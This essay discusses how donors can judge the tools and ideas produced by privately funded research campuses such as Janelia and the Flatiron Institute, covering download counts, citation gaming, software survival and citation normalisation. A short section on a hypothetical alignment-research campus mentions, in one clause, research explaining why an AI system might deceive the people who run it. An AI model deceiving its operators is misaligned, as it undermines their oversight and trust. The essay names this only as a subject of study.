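# Measuring the durable tools and ideas produced by donor-funded research campuses

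## Donor-funded research campuses and what a donor wants to know

A research campus is an institute that a donor owns and pays for, where in-house scientists are funded mainly by the donor instead of by outside grants. Foundations more commonly make grants. They invite proposals, a panel of scientists ranks them, and the winners do the work at their own universities. A donor with a campus employs the scientists directly and has to judge their work without that panel. The donor can use citations, counts of software use, records of tools sent to other laboratories, the later careers of people who leave, and comparisons with university laboratories. Any of these can mislead, and how far a donor should trust them depends on what the donor wants to find out.

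The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit organisation for biomedical research, opened the Janelia Research Campus in Ashburn, Virginia, in 2006. Its scientists work mainly on the brain and on cells, and according to Janelia's *About Us* page, they build tools such as microscopes, fluorescent dyes, sensors and software in all its research areas. An undated Janelia flyer gives an annual operating budget of $130 million and a staff of about 600. Group leaders run small laboratories and work at the bench themselves. They may not apply for outside grants. Janelia's *Our Model* states this rule alongside the HHMI motto "People Not Projects". Janelia now appoints group leaders for up to ten years and reviews them internally after five, in place of review by a grant panel.

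The Flatiron Institute in New York is the in-house research division of the Simons Foundation, which the mathematician and hedge fund founder Jim Simons set up with Marilyn Simons in 1994. The institute opened in 2016 and develops computational methods for several sciences. Its products include software for interpreting signals from electrodes in animal brains, fast simulations of the universe, and HumanBase, a repository that combines thousands of genetic datasets to show how genes act together in each human tissue. The foundation employs more than 500 people, about half of them scientists, according to its *About* page.

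The founders of the Flatiron Institute deliberately avoided funding its work through grant review. According to the Simons Foundation's *The Flatiron Institute* (2020), a good scientific program can take years to write, and university grants rarely pay for that work, so professors give the programming to graduate students. When the student leaves, nobody remains who knows how to maintain the code. At the launch, Marilyn Simons said the foundation had chosen not to hold its scientists to "the customary academic metrics or timescales" (Simons Foundation, *New Institute Pushes the Boundaries of Big Data*, 2016). Leslie Greengard, one of the first two directors, added that projects heavy in tool-building "don't lend themselves to regular patterns of publication".

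That freedom leaves the donor with less information. A grant panel not only awards money but also gives an outside opinion of each proposal by comparing it with its rivals. A campus goes without that opinion, and if its scientists do what the founders hoped, they may also publish less often than their university colleagues.

### The choice behind Janelia

In 2001, HHMI was discussing whether to build the campus that became Janelia or instead raise the number of HHMI investigators by 20 per cent, from 300 to 360 (Rubin and O'Shea, 2019, *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*). HHMI investigators are typically group leaders whom HHMI pays to continue working at their own universities or research institutions. By 2019, Janelia accounted for just under 15 per cent of HHMI's annual operating budget, and the investigators were still the largest item.

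A donor who has funded a research campus may ask whether the work is good, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether it was the best use of the money. People often treat these as one question, though the answers can differ.

In June 2026, for example, Janelia decided to close two research programmes, one on how the brain enables cognition and one on the physiology of cells in tissues, and to phase out work on rodents. It had started the programmes in 2019 and 2022 and had planned to fund each for fifteen years. *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (McMurray, 2026) quotes Gerald Rubin, the campus's head of biology, describing the investigators as "first-rate". Their work failed a different test, which Rubin put as "if they weren't doing it at Janelia, it wouldn't happen". According to Rubin, Janelia's work on neural circuits and microscopes passed this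 test when the campus opened because no one else was doing it. Whether work passes depends on what other laboratories are doing, so the result can change even if the quality of the work does not.

Some work is also unlikely to happen elsewhere because few people think it is worth doing. Janelia is putting the freed resources into *Danionella*, a small fish that stays transparent as an adult, so that researchers can image its whole brain while it behaves. Few laboratories study it. According to NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?*, Janelia's leaders expect the number of their scientists working on it to grow from about 10 to 100 or more. Nick Steinmetz, a neurobiologist at the University of Washington, objected to spending so much on a "niche topic of uncertain value in neuroscience" while other money for the field was so scarce. Philippe Mourrain of Stanford, who works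 with *Danionella*, thought the move made sense because neuroscience already relies so heavily on the mouse.

The donor's last question, whether this was the best use of the money, is the hardest because answering it requires knowing what would have happened if the campus had not existed or its money had gone elsewhere. For Janelia, the alternative is the work that some sixty more HHMI investigators would have done. Rubin and O'Shea are confident that Janelia did things nobody else would have done in the same time frame (they call this the "deletion test"), and they point out that its main achievements, such as validated tools and large collaborations, are in areas where HHMI investigators do not generally work. This is a fair argument that the work would not have happened anyway, but it does little to show that the money was better spent, since the more a campus's products differ from a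 university laboratory's, the harder they are to compare. Rubin and O'Shea expected the importance of the tools to take another decade to become clear, and thought that a comparison with academic laboratories would be difficult even then. Because Rubin was running Janelia at the time and O'Shea was president of HHMI, this admission probably deserves more weight than their confidence in Janelia's record.

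### Constructs, indicators and metrics

"Good" is a property that nobody can count. In *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI*, a review of ways to measure research software, Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026) use three terms for the steps from a property to a number. A construct is the property one wants to know about but cannot observe directly, such as scientific influence. An indicator is something countable that people take as a sign of the construct. A metric is a defined, repeatable computation that gives the indicator a value.

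Suppose a campus releases a software program and wants to know whether scientists elsewhere use it. The construct is reuse, meaning use of a tool or dataset by people outside the group that made it. The campus cannot observe every laboratory, so it uses downloads as an indicator. The metric is the exact way downloads are counted, for example the number of times a public registry delivered the program's files in a calendar month, excluding requests from the campus's own machines.

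Even a correctly calculated download count may be a poor guide, because a download shows access, not reuse. If a popular package needs the program to run, everyone who installs that package also downloads the program, and most of them will never know it exists. Servers that copy the registry add to the count, as do automatic tests that reinstall a program whenever a developer changes some code. A single laboratory running thirty of these tests a day would produce about 900 downloads a month. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues warn that such traffic can dominate the totals. The count can also be too low, because a university that installs the program once on a shared computer for two hundred people adds only one download.

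They advise starting with the decision and only then choosing a metric. A donor deciding whether to keep paying for a program's upkeep needs to know about reuse. A donor deciding whether to close a research area, as HHMI did in 2026, needs to know whether others would continue the work, and download counts are irrelevant to that question.

### Output, use and effect

Much of the confusion about what a campus has achieved comes from counting at one stage and drawing conclusions about another. GCaMP, a family of protein sensors that a Janelia team develops, makes the stages easy to tell apart. The sensors glow more brightly when calcium rises inside a cell, as it does when a neuron fires. Researchers put the gene for the protein into an animal's neurons and can then watch the neurons' activity under a microscope.

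The output is what the team made, which includes the sensors, the pieces of DNA that carry them, and three papers that describe them. Use is what other people did with these. By 2019 other publications had cited the three papers over 3,600 times, and the repository Addgene had sent out over 4,800 copies of the DNA. Rubin and O'Shea give these figures as evidence of reach, but they are only indicators of use, because a laboratory can order a sample and never use it, and an author can cite a paper without having used the sensor.

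The effect of that use is what those laboratories found that they would otherwise have missed or found later. Rubin and O'Shea write that the tools and datasets from Janelia's project teams "accelerate work in hundreds of laboratories". This claim about effect is believable, but we can't tell from the shipments how much the work sped up. To measure that, we would have to know what the laboratories would have done without GCaMP. Some would have recorded with electrodes, some would have waited for another group's sensor, and some would have studied something else. If a university group would have produced an equally good sensor two years later, Janelia's contribution is what researchers gained from having one two years sooner, no matter how many of them still use GCaMP twenty years on.

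A donor who judges groups only by their output will favour those that release a lot. Evidence of effect may take a decade to appear, and the donor will have several rounds of renewals to decide in the meantime. Most of the available numbers measure use, so the donor has to judge how much can be inferred from them about effect.

### Tools and ideas

For measurement purposes, a tool is something other people can use without understanding how its makers developed it. Examples include sensors, microscopes, programs and datasets, such as the wiring diagram of the fly brain that another Janelia team has been assembling. An idea is a claim, a concept or a way of posing a problem, which people adopt by understanding it.

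The distinction between tools and ideas matters because they leave different traces. Sharing a tool usually creates a record, such as an order, a licence or a download. An idea can spread without one, when somebody hears it in a talk or over lunch and works differently afterwards. A citation may record the influence if that person writes a paper and remembers where the idea came from.

The Flatiron Institute itself came from an idea of this sort. In June 2012 the Simons Foundation gathered a group of scientists at an inn in upstate New York to discuss large collaborations in their fields. One of them, the mathematician Ingrid Daubechies, proposed an institute the foundation had not asked for, which would build mathematical tools and software for very large datasets. The proposal led to a research centre within a year and to the much larger institute three years after that. Her proposal would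 not have appeared in any citation count, and people know of it because the foundation wrote an account of it.

Many products are both tools and ideas. A team at Flatiron has developed software that picks out individual neurons in microscope films of the brain. Another group could read the paper, understand the method and write its own program. The idea would then have spread without the tool, and a download count would miss that influence. Tools and ideas can also take different amounts of time to produce. Janelia plans to give other laboratories a map of the connections in the *Danionella* brain and better ways to record from it, and both can be counted once they are released. Janelia also wants to explain how a brain produces behaviour, which may take longer. O'Shea told NPR that she would be "ecstatic" if in ten years researchers understood a single complex behaviour, such as schooling.

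### Goodhart's law

An indicator may be a weak sign of its construct from the start, or it may become one because somebody acts on it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that an indicator loses its value as a sign once people stand to gain from raising it.

After a university reform in 2010, candidates for associate and full professorships in the sciences in Italy had to clear thresholds on at least two of three indicators: their number of journal articles, their number of citations, and their h-index, the largest number h such that they have h papers with at least h citations each. Citations to their own work counted. In *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) computed the share of each G10 country's citations that came from papers with an author in that country. Italy's share rose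 by 1.82 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, close to the group's average of 1.24. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by 8.29 points, against an average of 3.98. More international co-authorship would also raise the share, but Italy had seen no unusual growth in it. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that Italian scientists had begun citing themselves and one another to raise their citation counts.

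We can't tell anyone's motives from national totals, but Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) studied individuals in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*. They followed over 15,000 Italian professors and controlled for factors such as how many earlier papers each had available to cite. Self-citation rates rose by 9.5 per cent on average, with increases in every discipline and at every rank, and the size of the rise varied with what a professor stood to gain. Abramo and colleagues caution that this need not be cheating, because scientists who know that citations count may take more care to credit relevant earlier work. Whatever the motive, the counts rose without the research becoming any more useful.

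A common remedy is to use several indicators together, and Malviya-Thakur and colleagues recommend three to five from different families. Baccini and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since Italy used three indicators and a committee of referees. Their doubt is reasonable, but Italy's indicators were a poor test of the remedy. Two of the three were based on citations, and a candidate had to meet only two thresholds, so the same habit of inflating citations could be enough to meet both.

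The law applies to software as much as to papers. If a campus told its teams that renewal depended on downloads, a team could raise its count by having its test systems reinstall the program more often. *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* makes an exception for yes-or-no requirements, such as depositing code where the public can get it. In those cases the measure is itself the desired result, so trying to meet it does no harm.

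### An institute for alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. It produces tools, such as programs for inspecting the inside of a trained model, and ideas, such as explanations of why a system might deceive the people who run it.

A donor who built a campus for alignment research would again be paying scientists whom no grant panel had compared with their rivals. AI companies also employ alignment researchers, so the donor would have to ask which of the campus's results a company would have reached anyway, and how soon. The donor could instead have funded researchers at universities, just as HHMI could have funded sixty more investigators. It would also be harder than at Janelia to judge whether the work is good, because alignment researchers disagree about which results count as progress, while neuroscientists can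 check whether a sensor lights up when a neuron fires.

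## What makes a tool or an idea durable

A tool or idea is durable if people still use it or build on it after the novelty has worn off, the first funding has ended and the original makers have moved on. On a research campus, the funding condition is hard to check because the donor may pay the same team for decades. If a program's author still repairs it with the donor's money, the program may be useful, but nobody yet knows whether it would last without the author or the money.

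Durability is different from popularity and quality. Popularity is the number of people who use something at a given time, and it can collapse within a year or two. A well-made tool can lose its users because somebody makes a better one, and laboratories may keep an inferior tool for a decade because they have built their experiments around it. Survival alone doesn't make a tool durable, since a program can remain in working order on a public server for twenty years without anyone running it.

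### Two tools with the same total

Suppose a campus releases two tools in the same year and counts the papers that use each of them over the next ten years.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 300 | 250 | 180 | 110 | 70 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Tool B | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 | 130 | 150 | 170 | 190 | 1,000 |

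If a committee counts the papers after five years, it will find 910 for tool A and 250 for tool B. It will probably renew funding for the first team but not the second. Over the next five years, tool A adds 90 papers and tool B adds 750.

The committee could have seen some of this coming, because in the fifth year alone 90 papers used tool B and 70 used tool A. Use by age, the number of uses in each year since release, shows when one tool overtakes another, while a running total can hide this by combining the years. Even so, the yearly counts could not establish future use, because tool B could have stalled at 90 papers a year.

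*Is scientific literature subject to a 'sell-by-date'?* (Costas, van Leeuwen and van Raan, 2009) summarises the timing of a paper's citations by the year in which it reached half of all those it has received so far, excluding self-citations. It compares that year with the equivalent year for other papers from the same field and year of publication. Papers below the 25th percentile are "flashes in the pan", those above the 75th are "delayed", and the rest, including ties, are "normal". Among 8.3 million papers with at least five citations, 9.8 per cent were flashes in the pan, 20.0 per cent were delayed and 70.3 per cent were normal.

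By this method, tool A reaches its halfway point in year two and tool B in year eight. The result depends on the year of measurement. After only five years, tool B's halfway point would be year four, because there would be just 250 papers to count. The halfway point also doesn't reflect the scale of use, so a paper with five citations can be as "delayed" as one with five thousand.

Neither calculation shows whether the same laboratories keep using a tool. A hundred papers a year for ten years could come from a hundred laboratories that rely on it, or from a thousand that each try it once. A campus can check by calculating a return rate, which is the share of laboratories publishing with the tool in one year that publish with it again within, say, three years. The period has to suit the field, because three years would be too short to count a laboratory that still uses the tool but publishes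 every four years. A low return rate doesn't necessarily mean that the tool disappointed its users, since some laboratories need it to answer only one question.

### A tool replaced by its successor

Nakai and colleagues reported the first GCaMP calcium sensor in 2001. According to *Fluorescent Indicators For Biological Imaging of Monatomic Ions*, sensors of this type could not compete with chemical dyes for brightness or stability until GCaMP3 appeared. *Lighting Up Ca2+ Dynamics in Animal Models* dates that version to 2009, GCaMP5 to 2012, GCaMP6 to 2013 and jGCaMP7 to 2019.

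To make the next version, jGCaMP8, Zhang, Rózsa and colleagues (2023, *Fast and sensitive GCaMP calcium indicators for imaging neural populations*) replaced one short stretch of GCaMP6 with alternatives, then mutated the most promising results and screened 813 variants in neurons. The sensors they chose brighten nearly ten times faster than earlier GCaMPs when a neuron fires.

If a campus counts each version of a tool separately, every improvement shortens the life of the version before it, and a team that never improved its tool would look better than one that did. It makes more sense to treat an older version as durable if people are still building on it, so the campus should count the whole family of versions as well as each one. But a campus may not deserve all the credit for a family's use. Janelia, for example, cannot claim all the use of later GCaMP sensors, because the first one came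 out five years before Janelia opened.

Old versions can also stay in use after better ones arrive. GCaMP6 has remained a common choice in recent studies of how brain activity affects blood flow, according to the review *Fluorescent sensors for intracellular signaling in the brain*. Laboratories may have good reasons to stay with it, such as being able to compare new recordings with old ones.

The best evidence of durability comes from people who build on a tool without its makers. Zhang and colleagues tested jGCaMP8 in flies, mice and cultured neurons but did not show that it worked in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, another common laboratory animal. *Adapting and optimizing GCaMP8f for use in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes a version for the worm. A new version made outside Janelia shows that the tool can develop without Janelia's continued funding, which a new version from Janelia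 cannot show.

### Ideas too familiar to cite

Physicists seldom cite Einstein's 1915 paper when they write about general relativity. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes such common knowledge that people stop citing its source. Anyone who judged the idea's durability by its citations would wrongly conclude that it was fading.

*Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2023) measures how often papers use an idea's name without citing any of the papers that introduced it, which it calls a hidden citation. Meng and colleagues used machine learning on the full text of papers to find topics with distinctive names, and matched each name to its founding paper or papers. Across 343 topics in physics, founding papers had on average 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary citation. The 1981 paper that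 introduced cosmological inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had 8.8 for every ordinary citation. Meng and colleagues treat the figures for single papers as provisional, because their method works on topics and has to divide the credit among papers afterwards.

Twenty years after an idea first appeared, a paper that mentioned it was about 20 per cent less likely to cite the founding work. The more often physicists mentioned a topic, the less likely they were to cite its source (a correlation of −0.61), so citations become a worse guide to an idea's use as it spreads. Some of the credit moves to textbooks and reviews. For most of the topics that Meng and colleagues examined closely, around 60 per cent of the hidden citations (mentions of an idea that don't cite its founding work) came from papers that cited another work that cited the founding one.

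Citations to an idea can fall because people have forgotten it or because they now use it without citing its source. A campus can often tell which by searching the text of papers for the idea's name. If mentions hold steady while citations fall, the idea is still in use. The search has to include the field's name for the idea, which may differ from the one its originators chose. For 78.8 per cent of the founding papers, the field's name appeared in neither the title nor the abstract. This method can't find an idea that never acquired its own name, so the campus would have to ask people where they got it.

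### Finished programs and abandoned ones

Researchers often use updates to judge whether software is still active, because every public change to a program's code leaves a dated record called a commit. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) applies this measure to 27 projects for testing how well machine-learning models perform under difficult conditions. It counts a project as inactive after 180 days without a commit, and 22 of the 27 were inactive.

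That proportion alone does not give the typical lifespan, because the projects began at different times and the five active ones might last another month or another decade. The study therefore used a Kaplan–Meier survival curve, which estimates the share of projects that reach each age. At each age when a project went inactive, the study calculated the fraction of projects still under observation that remained active, then multiplied these fractions together. The active projects count up to their present age and then leave the calculation.

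In an example with ten programs, two go inactive at age one, which leaves 8 out of 10. Three more are only two years old and still active, so they leave the calculation at that age. Of the remaining five, one goes inactive at age three, which leaves 4 out of 5. The estimated share that lasts beyond three years is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Leaving out the three young programs would give 57 per cent, and assuming that all three last beyond three years would give 70 per cent.

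The arithmetic is sound, but the curve is only as accurate as the rule for deciding when a program has died. A small program that does one job correctly may need no changes for years, but it would count as dead under the 180-day rule. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues warn of this mistake in their 2026 review. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025), treats finished projects as occasional exceptions, because most software needs regular work to keep up with changes in the systems around it.

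Recent commits are probably a good sign of durability for most software, but a donor deciding about one program can check directly whether it still installs on a current computer and gives correct answers, whether new papers use it, and whether anyone responds to fault reports. A finished program should pass the first two checks even if its commits stopped years ago. A team can also keep changing a program that has no users, so recent commits don't prove that a program is useful. According to the 2026 review, AI-assisted commits will probably make activity an even less reliable sign of human maintenance.

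The choice of programs matters as much as the rule. Malviya Thakur and colleagues describe an earlier study in which software had a median life of 15 days in computational science and five years in computer science. That study included scripts that scientists posted to accompany a paper and never meant to maintain. The 2025 study concentrated on 18,247 projects that were more likely to be meant to last, and found that computer science had the shortest average lifespan of any field. Scientific projects as a whole outlived similar non-scientific ones. Projects lasted longer when other programs depended on them and when people from government took part, but less long when academics were involved. These are associations, so a donor can't assume that moving a program out of a university would extend its life.

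An active, widely used program can still depend on one person. Software researchers measure this dependence with the truck factor, the smallest number of developers who would have to quit, or be hit by a truck, before a project got into serious trouble. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) describes one way to estimate it, which is to identify who knows each file best and then find the smallest group who are the main authors of at least half the files. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) estimated a truck factor of one for 34 per cent of the systems studied and two for another 31 per cent.

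The developers themselves were less worried. Developers of 24 systems (39 per cent) agreed that losing these people would cause trouble, but developers of 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over. *Myth* (2024), which disputes that losing core developers is critical, cites a study of 18 projects in which developers who had abandoned a project had a 35 to 55 per cent chance of returning.

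A low truck factor is therefore a warning, but what happens after the key people leave is much better evidence. A campus with fixed terms will get that evidence regularly. Rubin and O'Shea expect nearly all of Janelia's scientists to take jobs elsewhere eventually, so two or three years after each departure, the campus could check whether anyone had taken over the programs that person left behind.

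### Papers ignored for years

Some papers attract almost no attention for decades and then become important. Bibliometricians, who study publications statistically, call them Sleeping Beauties. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) devised the beauty coefficient to score them. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For every year up to the peak, they divide the gap between the line and the actual count by that year's citations (or by one if there were none), then add up the results.

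A paper with no citations for ten years and 20 in the next year would score 90. If it had instead received five citations in each of the first ten years, it would score 13.5, because dividing by the yearly count lowers the score of papers that people were already citing.

Ke and colleagues calculated the coefficient for 22 million papers and found no natural boundary between Sleeping Beauties and the rest. Many Sleeping Beauties became influential more than fifty years after publication. One of the high-scoring physics papers was Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 argument that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Ke and colleagues regard their results as evidence against judging papers by their early citations.

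Early neglect gives a donor little reason to expect that work will later be vindicated. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) found that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years had about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a Sleeping Beauty. This is compatible with Ke and colleagues' finding because they measured delays of every size, while the 2019 study set a minimum for how long a paper had to go with little citation and how strongly citations had to pick up afterward. Shorter delays are still common enough to make a five-year review unreliable.

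Late recognition is also different from durability. In the earlier example, both tools would have a beauty coefficient of zero, tool A because its best year was its first and tool B because its use rose in a straight line. The coefficient ignores use after the peak, so a paper that scientists take up after forty years and drop two years later can score as highly as one they go on using. Under the definition used here, a paper is not durable while nobody is using it. It becomes durable if people take it up and keep using it, so a correct verdict can become wrong a decade later.

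### When to judge

Costas and colleagues report that a typical paper is cited most three or four years after publication. A five-year review, such as the one Janelia's new group leaders face, will therefore mostly measure work that is still new. After fifteen years a donor may know which tools lasted, but the people who made them will often have left, so the answer can only guide the next round of appointments. An early review can still look for signs of durability, such as rising yearly use, laboratories that use the tool again and outsiders who adapt it, though these are not proof.

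In 2019, Rubin and O'Shea thought it would take another decade, until 2029, to judge Janelia's tools. In the same article they explained the fifteen-year terms for areas of research. They based the length on Janelia's progress up to then, and argued for fixing it in advance because nobody can tell at the time when a campus has begun to add less to a field. They also wanted turnover and a sense of urgency, so the term is not an estimate of how long it takes to judge a tool, and they expected tool-building to follow a less definite timetable.

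The 2026 decision to phase out rodent work will test whether some of those tools can outlast the programme. McMurray reports that six to eight laboratories have about three years to finish and move, with an extra $1 million each for the transition. Janelia's *jGCaMP8 transgenic mice* records that the sensor team has already placed mice carrying jGCaMP8 with The Jackson Laboratory, an outside repository. Other scientists should therefore be able to get the mice after Janelia's rodent laboratories close.

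That arrangement keeps the mouse lines alive. They would show durability if laboratories elsewhere were still using these mice, or breeding new lines from them, well after 2029. A decline in use would be harder to interpret, because a better sensor from another group could cause it as easily as the loss of Janelia's support. The sensors also work in flies, so the tools made for rodents will give the clearer result.

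The test will come too early for some of the work. A group leader in the programme on cognition told McMurray that four or five years had been enough to set up the experiments but not to turn them into publishable papers. If a laboratory closes before it can release a tool, a reviewer in 2035 will have no later use to count and no way of knowing whether the tool would have lasted.

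## Citations as a measure of ideas

Citation counts are the usual measure of how far an idea has spread among scientists. Using them to judge an idea's value assumes that researchers cite the work that influenced them, that more influential work tends to be more valuable, and that counts are fairly comparable between papers. If all three assumptions are true, a donor can learn something about the worth of a campus's ideas by ranking its papers by citations. Each assumption has well-known exceptions, but defenders of citation counts reply that the assumptions only need to be true on average.

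### Why researchers cite

In 1977 the sociologist Nigel Gilbert complained that there was no accepted theory of why scientists cite some papers and not others, so nobody knew what citation counts measured. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argue that the many studies since then have only confirmed how varied the reasons are. Authors cite papers to persuade readers, to criticise, to show which school of thought they belong to, and sometimes because everyone else cites them.

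Citations that don't reflect influence do little harm if they make up the same share of every paper's total. If a third of each paper's citations are ceremonial, a paper with 90 citations has 60 that reflect influence and a paper with 30 has 20, so the ranking stays the same. But some errors favour particular papers. Physicists omit the source of a famous idea more often than the source of an obscure one, and Italian professors cited themselves more once promotion depended on citations. Averaging over more papers doesn't remove these errors, and it can't help a donor who wants to judge one paper or a small laboratory with a dozen papers.

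AI tools may be weakening the first premise further. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, compared authors whose abstracts began to show statistical signs of AI writing with similar authors whose abstracts did not. The AI users became about 12 per cent more likely to cite books, and the documents they cited were on average 0.38 years newer. The tools may have led them to useful work they would have missed, but may also have supplied references they barely read. Citation records do not distinguish these cases, and in the second, a citation would not even show that the author knew the work.

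### Fame and citations

The second premise fails if scientists focus on the wrong things. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that famous scientists get more credit than obscure ones for work of the same quality, which he called the Matthew effect. If the effect is strong, a donor who hires famous scientists will see high citation counts whatever those scientists do on the campus. The effect is hard to test because famous scientists may also do better work.

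Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, avoided this problem by studying papers published before their authors became more famous. They followed 424 scientists whom HHMI had appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003, and 2,375 others who had won early-career prizes in the same fields. For each paper that an investigator had published before the appointment, they looked for a twin by one of the prize winners. The twin had to come from the same journal and year, have a similar number of authors, have the prize winner in the investigator's position on the author list, and have been cited at nearly the same rate up to the appointment. They found twins for 3,636 papers, about half. HHMI's money could not have improved a paper that was already published, so a citation gap that opened after the appointment would suggest that readers were responding to the author's new status.

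Papers published two or more years before the appointment showed no gain in citations in the main comparison. Papers from the year just before it gained about three citations in the following year and 24 over ten years, while the average control paper had 68 in total. Going from 68 to 92 citations moves a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st. The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and larger for investigators who had been less eminent. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that status matters most when readers are unsure how good a paper is.

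Azoulay and colleagues' design is weakest for the newest papers, which is where they found the effect. A paper published a few months before the appointment had hardly any citation history to match, so HHMI's selectors may have recognised papers that would soon be heavily cited. They found that the extra citations mostly did not come from the sort of senior scientists who sit on the selection panel. That rules out panel members citing their own choices, but not their skill at spotting promising papers. The true effect of status could therefore be smaller than 24 citations.

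This is fairly good support for the second premise, since even a major honour barely changed citations to older papers. Still, a campus should not count a rise in citations to a new hire's latest papers as its own achievement. A paper's influence can also differ from its value for reasons other than fame. For example, it can collect hundreds of citations from people explaining why it is wrong.

### The choice of field

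Raw citation counts are not comparable across fields or publication years. Cell biologists publish more papers than mathematicians and cite more sources in each, so the average cell biology paper receives more citations. Older papers have also had more time to be cited. A field-normalised citation score corrects for these differences by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type. A score of 1.0 is average.

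The correction depends on how the field is defined. Suppose a paper describing a program for picking out neurons in microscope films has 60 citations. One database classifies it under a branch of neuroscience where the average is 20, so it scores 60 ÷ 20 = 3.0. Another classifies it under a branch of cell biology where the average is 60, so it scores 60 ÷ 60 = 1.0. The same 60 citations make the paper look three times as influential as its peers in the first database and ordinary in the second.

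The choice of field matters a great deal for a research campus, because papers on methods often belong to several fields and a campus that builds tools will have many such papers. Databases often assign a paper's field by its journal, so the choice of journal can determine the paper's field-normalized score. A donor can calculate the score for each plausible field and report the range, such as 1.0 to 3.0. The score is also unstable for very recent papers, because if the field average is two citations, each new citation adds 0.5.

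### The most-cited papers

A few papers receive a large share of all citations, so one of them can greatly raise a group's average. Suppose a campus has 100 papers, of which 99 score 1.0, the average for their field, and one scores 101. The campus's average is 2.0, which makes it look twice as good as its field even though only one of its papers is above average.

Top-percentile counts avoid this. An evaluator ranks all papers of the same field, year and type by citations, finds the cut-off for the top 1 per cent, and counts how many of the campus's papers are above it. The campus in the example has one such paper out of 100, which is what one would expect of an average institution. The drawback is that the method counts a paper just above the cut-off the same as one with fifty times as many citations, so it loses a lot of information that matters to a donor hoping for a few great ideas.

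Counting a campus's papers among the most cited 1 per cent is unreliable because the numbers are small. An average campus with 400 papers should have about four. If each paper's chance were independent, it would have eight or more about one time in twenty, so eight is only weak evidence that a campus is better than average. An average laboratory with 30 papers would have at least one about a quarter of the time. Evaluators often use the top 5 or 10 per cent instead to get larger numbers, but those papers are less exceptional.

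Azoulay and colleagues measured each scientist's earlier success by counting "hits", which they defined as papers in the top 5 per cent by citations for their year among all papers in PubMed, the main database for the life sciences. A cut-off like this favours the fields of biology and medicine that cite the most. That did little harm to a comparison among scientists in similar fields, but it would distort a comparison between, for example, Janelia's neuroscientists and researchers at a cancer institute.

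### Sharing the credit

Suppose a paper has ten authors at four institutions, and only one of the ten works at the campus. Under full counting, each institution gets credit for a whole paper, so the paper is counted four times. Under fractional counting, the institutions share credit for one paper, and the campus gets 0.25 if the evaluator divides the credit by institution or 0.1 if by author.

The counting method can change a campus's average as well as its total. If this paper has a field-normalised score of 5.0 and the campus's only other paper, written entirely in-house, scores 1.0, full counting gives an average of 3.0. Weighting each paper by the campus's share of its authors gives an average of (1 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 5.0) ÷ 1.1, or about 1.4.

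Full counting rewards a campus for putting its name on other people's large projects. Fractional counting can give a campus too little credit, since its one author on a paper may have invented the microscope that made the work possible. Some journals print statements of who did what, and a donor would probably learn more from reading them for the twenty most important papers than from either formula. For hundreds of papers, a donor can calculate the result both ways and be suspicious of any conclusion that holds under only one method.

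### The review of the BRAIN Initiative

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, began its BRAIN Initiative in 2014 to develop new ways of studying the brain. The initiative's programmes on brain circuits spent about $1 billion over ten years. Bader, Bingham and colleagues, most of whom work at NIH, reviewed the results in *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience* (2025).

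Bader and colleagues used the Relative Citation Ratio, a normalised score that compares a paper with the papers others cite alongside it, rather than with a fixed field. A ratio of 1.0 is typical for related papers from the same year. They also reported raw citations, and compared the BRAIN awards with 127 ordinary NIH research grants in neuroscience, which had produced 2,095 papers. All the figures below are medians.

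| Type of award | Citations per award | Citations per $1 million | Relative Citation Ratio per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NIH grants | 191 | 117 | 1.1 |
| BRAIN, small projects | 48 | 14 | 1.7 |
| BRAIN, recordings inside the human brain | 73 | 21 | 1.9 |
| BRAIN, large teams | 669 | 195 | 2.6 |
| BRAIN, computational tools | 79 | 23 | 1.2 |

Every BRAIN programme in the table did better than the ordinary grants on the normalised score, but only the large teams did better on raw citations. The small projects had a quarter of the citations of an ordinary grant and an even smaller fraction per dollar, partly because they had produced fewer papers, a median of four against nine. Age probably contributed too, because NIH began offering these awards only around 2017, and raw citations, unlike the normalised score, are not adjusted for a paper's age. The normalised score is the better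 guide to how other scientists received each paper, but it doesn't measure how many papers the money bought, which a donor would also want to know.

The awards for computational tools had the lowest ratio among the BRAIN programmes. Bader and colleagues caution that a tool can have many users without attracting many citations, so the ratio may understate the tools' value.

The first version of the review, *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023*, had no comparison group. A referee pointed out that work good enough to win a competitive grant is likely to attract more citations than the average paper in its field, so high normalised scores might reflect a "grant review" effect rather than anything special about BRAIN. In response, Bader and colleagues added the 127 ordinary grants.

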